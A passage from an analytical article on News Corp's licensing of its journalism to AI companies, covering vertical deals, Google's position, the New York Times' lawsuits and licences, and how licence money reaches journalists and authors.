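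News Corp should be able to charge a specialised firm more, relative to the firm's size, than it can charge OpenAI or Meta. ChatGPT can draw on thousands of sources, and few users would leave if it lost one of them. A company that sells an AI assistant to oil traders may have only two or three possible suppliers of reliable energy price data. Its customers also pay a lot for each subscription and can lose money if an answer is wrong. But such a firm has far fewer customers than Meta, so News Corp would need many vertical deals to match the revenue from one horizontal deal.

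Dow Jones already makes much of its money this way, with or without AI. In fiscal 2026, its Risk & Compliance business, which helps banks and other companies check whom they are dealing with, had revenue of $392 million, and its energy business had $301 million. Together, that is almost seven times the reported maximum from OpenAI and Meta.

Vertical deals are dangerous because the licensee may compete with Dow Jones. An AI start-up that screens companies for sanctions risk would be a useful customer for the Journal's archive but also a rival to Risk & Compliance. Thomson Reuters faced the same choice with Ross and refused to license its legal material. News Corp could limit what a licensee may build, but then the licence would be worth less.

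Dow Jones also buys AI rights from other publishers for Factiva, a searchable database of articles that businesses pay to use. Nieman Lab reported in November 2024 that Dow Jones had agreed terms for AI use with nearly 4,000 publishers, which receive royalties when Factiva's AI summaries draw on their articles. These deals are perhaps the best evidence that News Corp believes in paying for content as well as being paid for it. They also show that a company can license news for AI from thousands of publishers, at least when it already has contracts with them.

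### Deals since August 2026

Thomson promised "significant deals" in August, but News Corp had not publicly announced one by early December. In its next quarterly results, reported on 4 November, revenue for July to September rose 6% to $2.28 billion and segment EBITDA rose 19% to $403 million, with growth at Dow Jones, HarperCollins and the property businesses, according to Editor and Publisher's *News Corp revenue rises, with growth across most segments*. At the annual shareholder meeting that Walen reported on a few days later, Thomson repeated his slogan, but there was no word of a new licensee.

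After four months, it is too early to call the promise broken, since the OpenAI and Meta deals each came three or four months after similar remarks. News Corp may never announce some vertical deals. Nine Entertainment, the Australian owner of The Sydney Morning Herald, disclosed in February 2026 that it had licensed content to two Australian companies for their internal AI systems, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026). News Corp could have similar customers. The terms of its settlement with Brave are secret and may also include a licence.

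Later in November, The Times of London, a News Corp paper, ran an article headlined "Pay Us for Our Content", which appears in White's media newsletter (*Pay Us for Our Content*, 2026). The headline described News Corp as demanding its share from AI giants, so News Corp had evidently not finished its talks with at least some large companies.

### Where Google stands

Thomson did not mention Google on the August call, although it has more influence over newspapers' traffic than OpenAI and Meta combined. No AI licence between Google and News Corp had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

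Google and News Corp do other business together. In 2021 Google agreed to pay for three years to show News Corp's journalism in News Showcase, a section of Google's news products. Factiva built its AI summaries with Google's Gemini models.

Google has generally avoided describing its payments to publishers as payments for AI use. Tobitt notes that Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, did not mention licensing. Google described them as extensions of existing commercial partnerships, most of which fall under News Showcase. Publishers are paid either way, but Google avoids conceding that it needs permission. If Google labelled a contract as an AI licence, that contract could become evidence against it in court, much as News Corp used its own licences as evidence of a market in the Brave case.

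Google also has a bargaining advantage that OpenAI lacks. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler loses only a few visitors. But for much of the time since Google launched its AI summaries, a newspaper that wanted to stay out of them also had to limit how its articles appeared in ordinary search results, which few could risk. Penske Media challenged Google's conduct under antitrust law and lost in September 2026.

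Google may be paying publishers more than it admits. White's newsletter also lists a report by the Belgian site DaarDaar that Mediahuis, a large European newspaper group, secretly made a €40 million deal with Google. If the money covers AI, the secrecy makes it harder for other publishers to ask for the same price.

### Publishers that chose differently

The New York Times, the best-known publisher to have fought the AI companies, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, while News Corp was negotiating, and has since sued Perplexity and Brave. The paper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told the World News Media Congress in 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response to abuses by AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*.

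The strongest reason for resisting is that publishers are "fragmented". A chatbot can do without any one newspaper but would struggle if it lost them all, so publishers that negotiate separately have little bargaining power. The first to sign may also set a low price for the others. Thomson boasts that OpenAI and Meta have set benchmarks for the industry, but a benchmark of about 1% of revenue could become a ceiling. And a publisher that helps ChatGPT give better answers about the news may be encouraging its readers to go there first.

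A licence brings in money now, while the law is uncertain. If courts decide that training and most AI answers are fair use, publishers that signed in 2024 will have had five years of fees, while those that held out will have paid their lawyers for nothing. A licence can also cover things a publisher could not win in court, such as links, credit and a say in how the product displays its articles. Under Nine's July 2026 agreement with Microsoft, for example, the Copilot assistant shows headlines, snippets and summaries, and sends users to Nine's sites for the full story. The companies did not disclose the price.

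The two camps overlap. The Times, which sued OpenAI, agreed in May 2025 to license its journalism, its recipes and The Athletic's sports coverage to Amazon for $20 million to $25 million a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is a little under 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue, while News Corp's reported yearly average from OpenAI is about 1% of the combined revenue of Dow Jones and News Media. Relative to its size, the Times got nearly as much from one buyer as News Corp did, and its lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't seem to have deterred Amazon.

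Suing AI companies is expensive, though. The Times reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, about half of what Amazon now pays it in a year. Few local newspapers could afford that. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI but settled in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement, so like News Corp it now has a deal with the company.

*NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 publishers, including The New York Times and The Economist, joined SPUR in October 2026. The coalition sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Common standards could make licensing cheaper for small publishers, which cannot each negotiate with every AI developer. Agreeing on a common price would be harder, because competitors that fix prices risk breaking competition law.

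### Who gets the money

Thomson talks about "our journalists" and "our authors" when he explains why AI companies should pay, but the payments for news go to News Corp. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what its staff write for their jobs. A Journal reporter whose investigation ChatGPT quotes is entitled to a share of the payments only if an employment or union contract provides for it. British law is similar. Australian law reserves a few rights for newspaper journalists, such as the right to republish their articles in a book, but otherwise favours the publisher.

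Freelancers may be in a better position. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that publishers could not put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without the freelancers' permission. Publishers responded by writing broader rights into their contracts, so a freelancer's rights in a particular article usually depend on the contract they signed. The archive that OpenAI licensed could include older articles whose authors never gave up those rights.

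The journalists may still benefit indirectly if the licences pay for jobs, but this can't be traced because the money goes into the same accounts as News Corp's other income. In fiscal 2026, News Corp spent $643 million buying back its own shares, more than six times the maximum that OpenAI and Meta would pay in a full year. Foxtel's repayment of about $380 million in loans helped to fund the purchases. News Corp also launched a newspaper, the California Post.

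Publishers could share the money more directly. French law entitles journalists to an appropriate share of certain payments that technology companies make for news, and Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI deals. If News Corp did the same with $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta, its journalists would receive $25 million a year.

Book authors have more control because they usually keep the copyright and license it to a publisher. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some of them to let a technology company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, train AI models on their older non-fiction books for three years. The fee was $5,000 per book, half of it for the author, and authors could refuse. The children's author Daniel Kibblesmith published the offer he received and turned it down.

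An author who accepted would have earned $2,500 for three years' use. From the Anthropic settlement, the author and publisher can each expect about $1,500 per book. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed HarperCollins's decision to ask authors first but objected to the equal split. It argued that the right belonged to the author and the publisher added little to its sale, so most of the money should go to the author.
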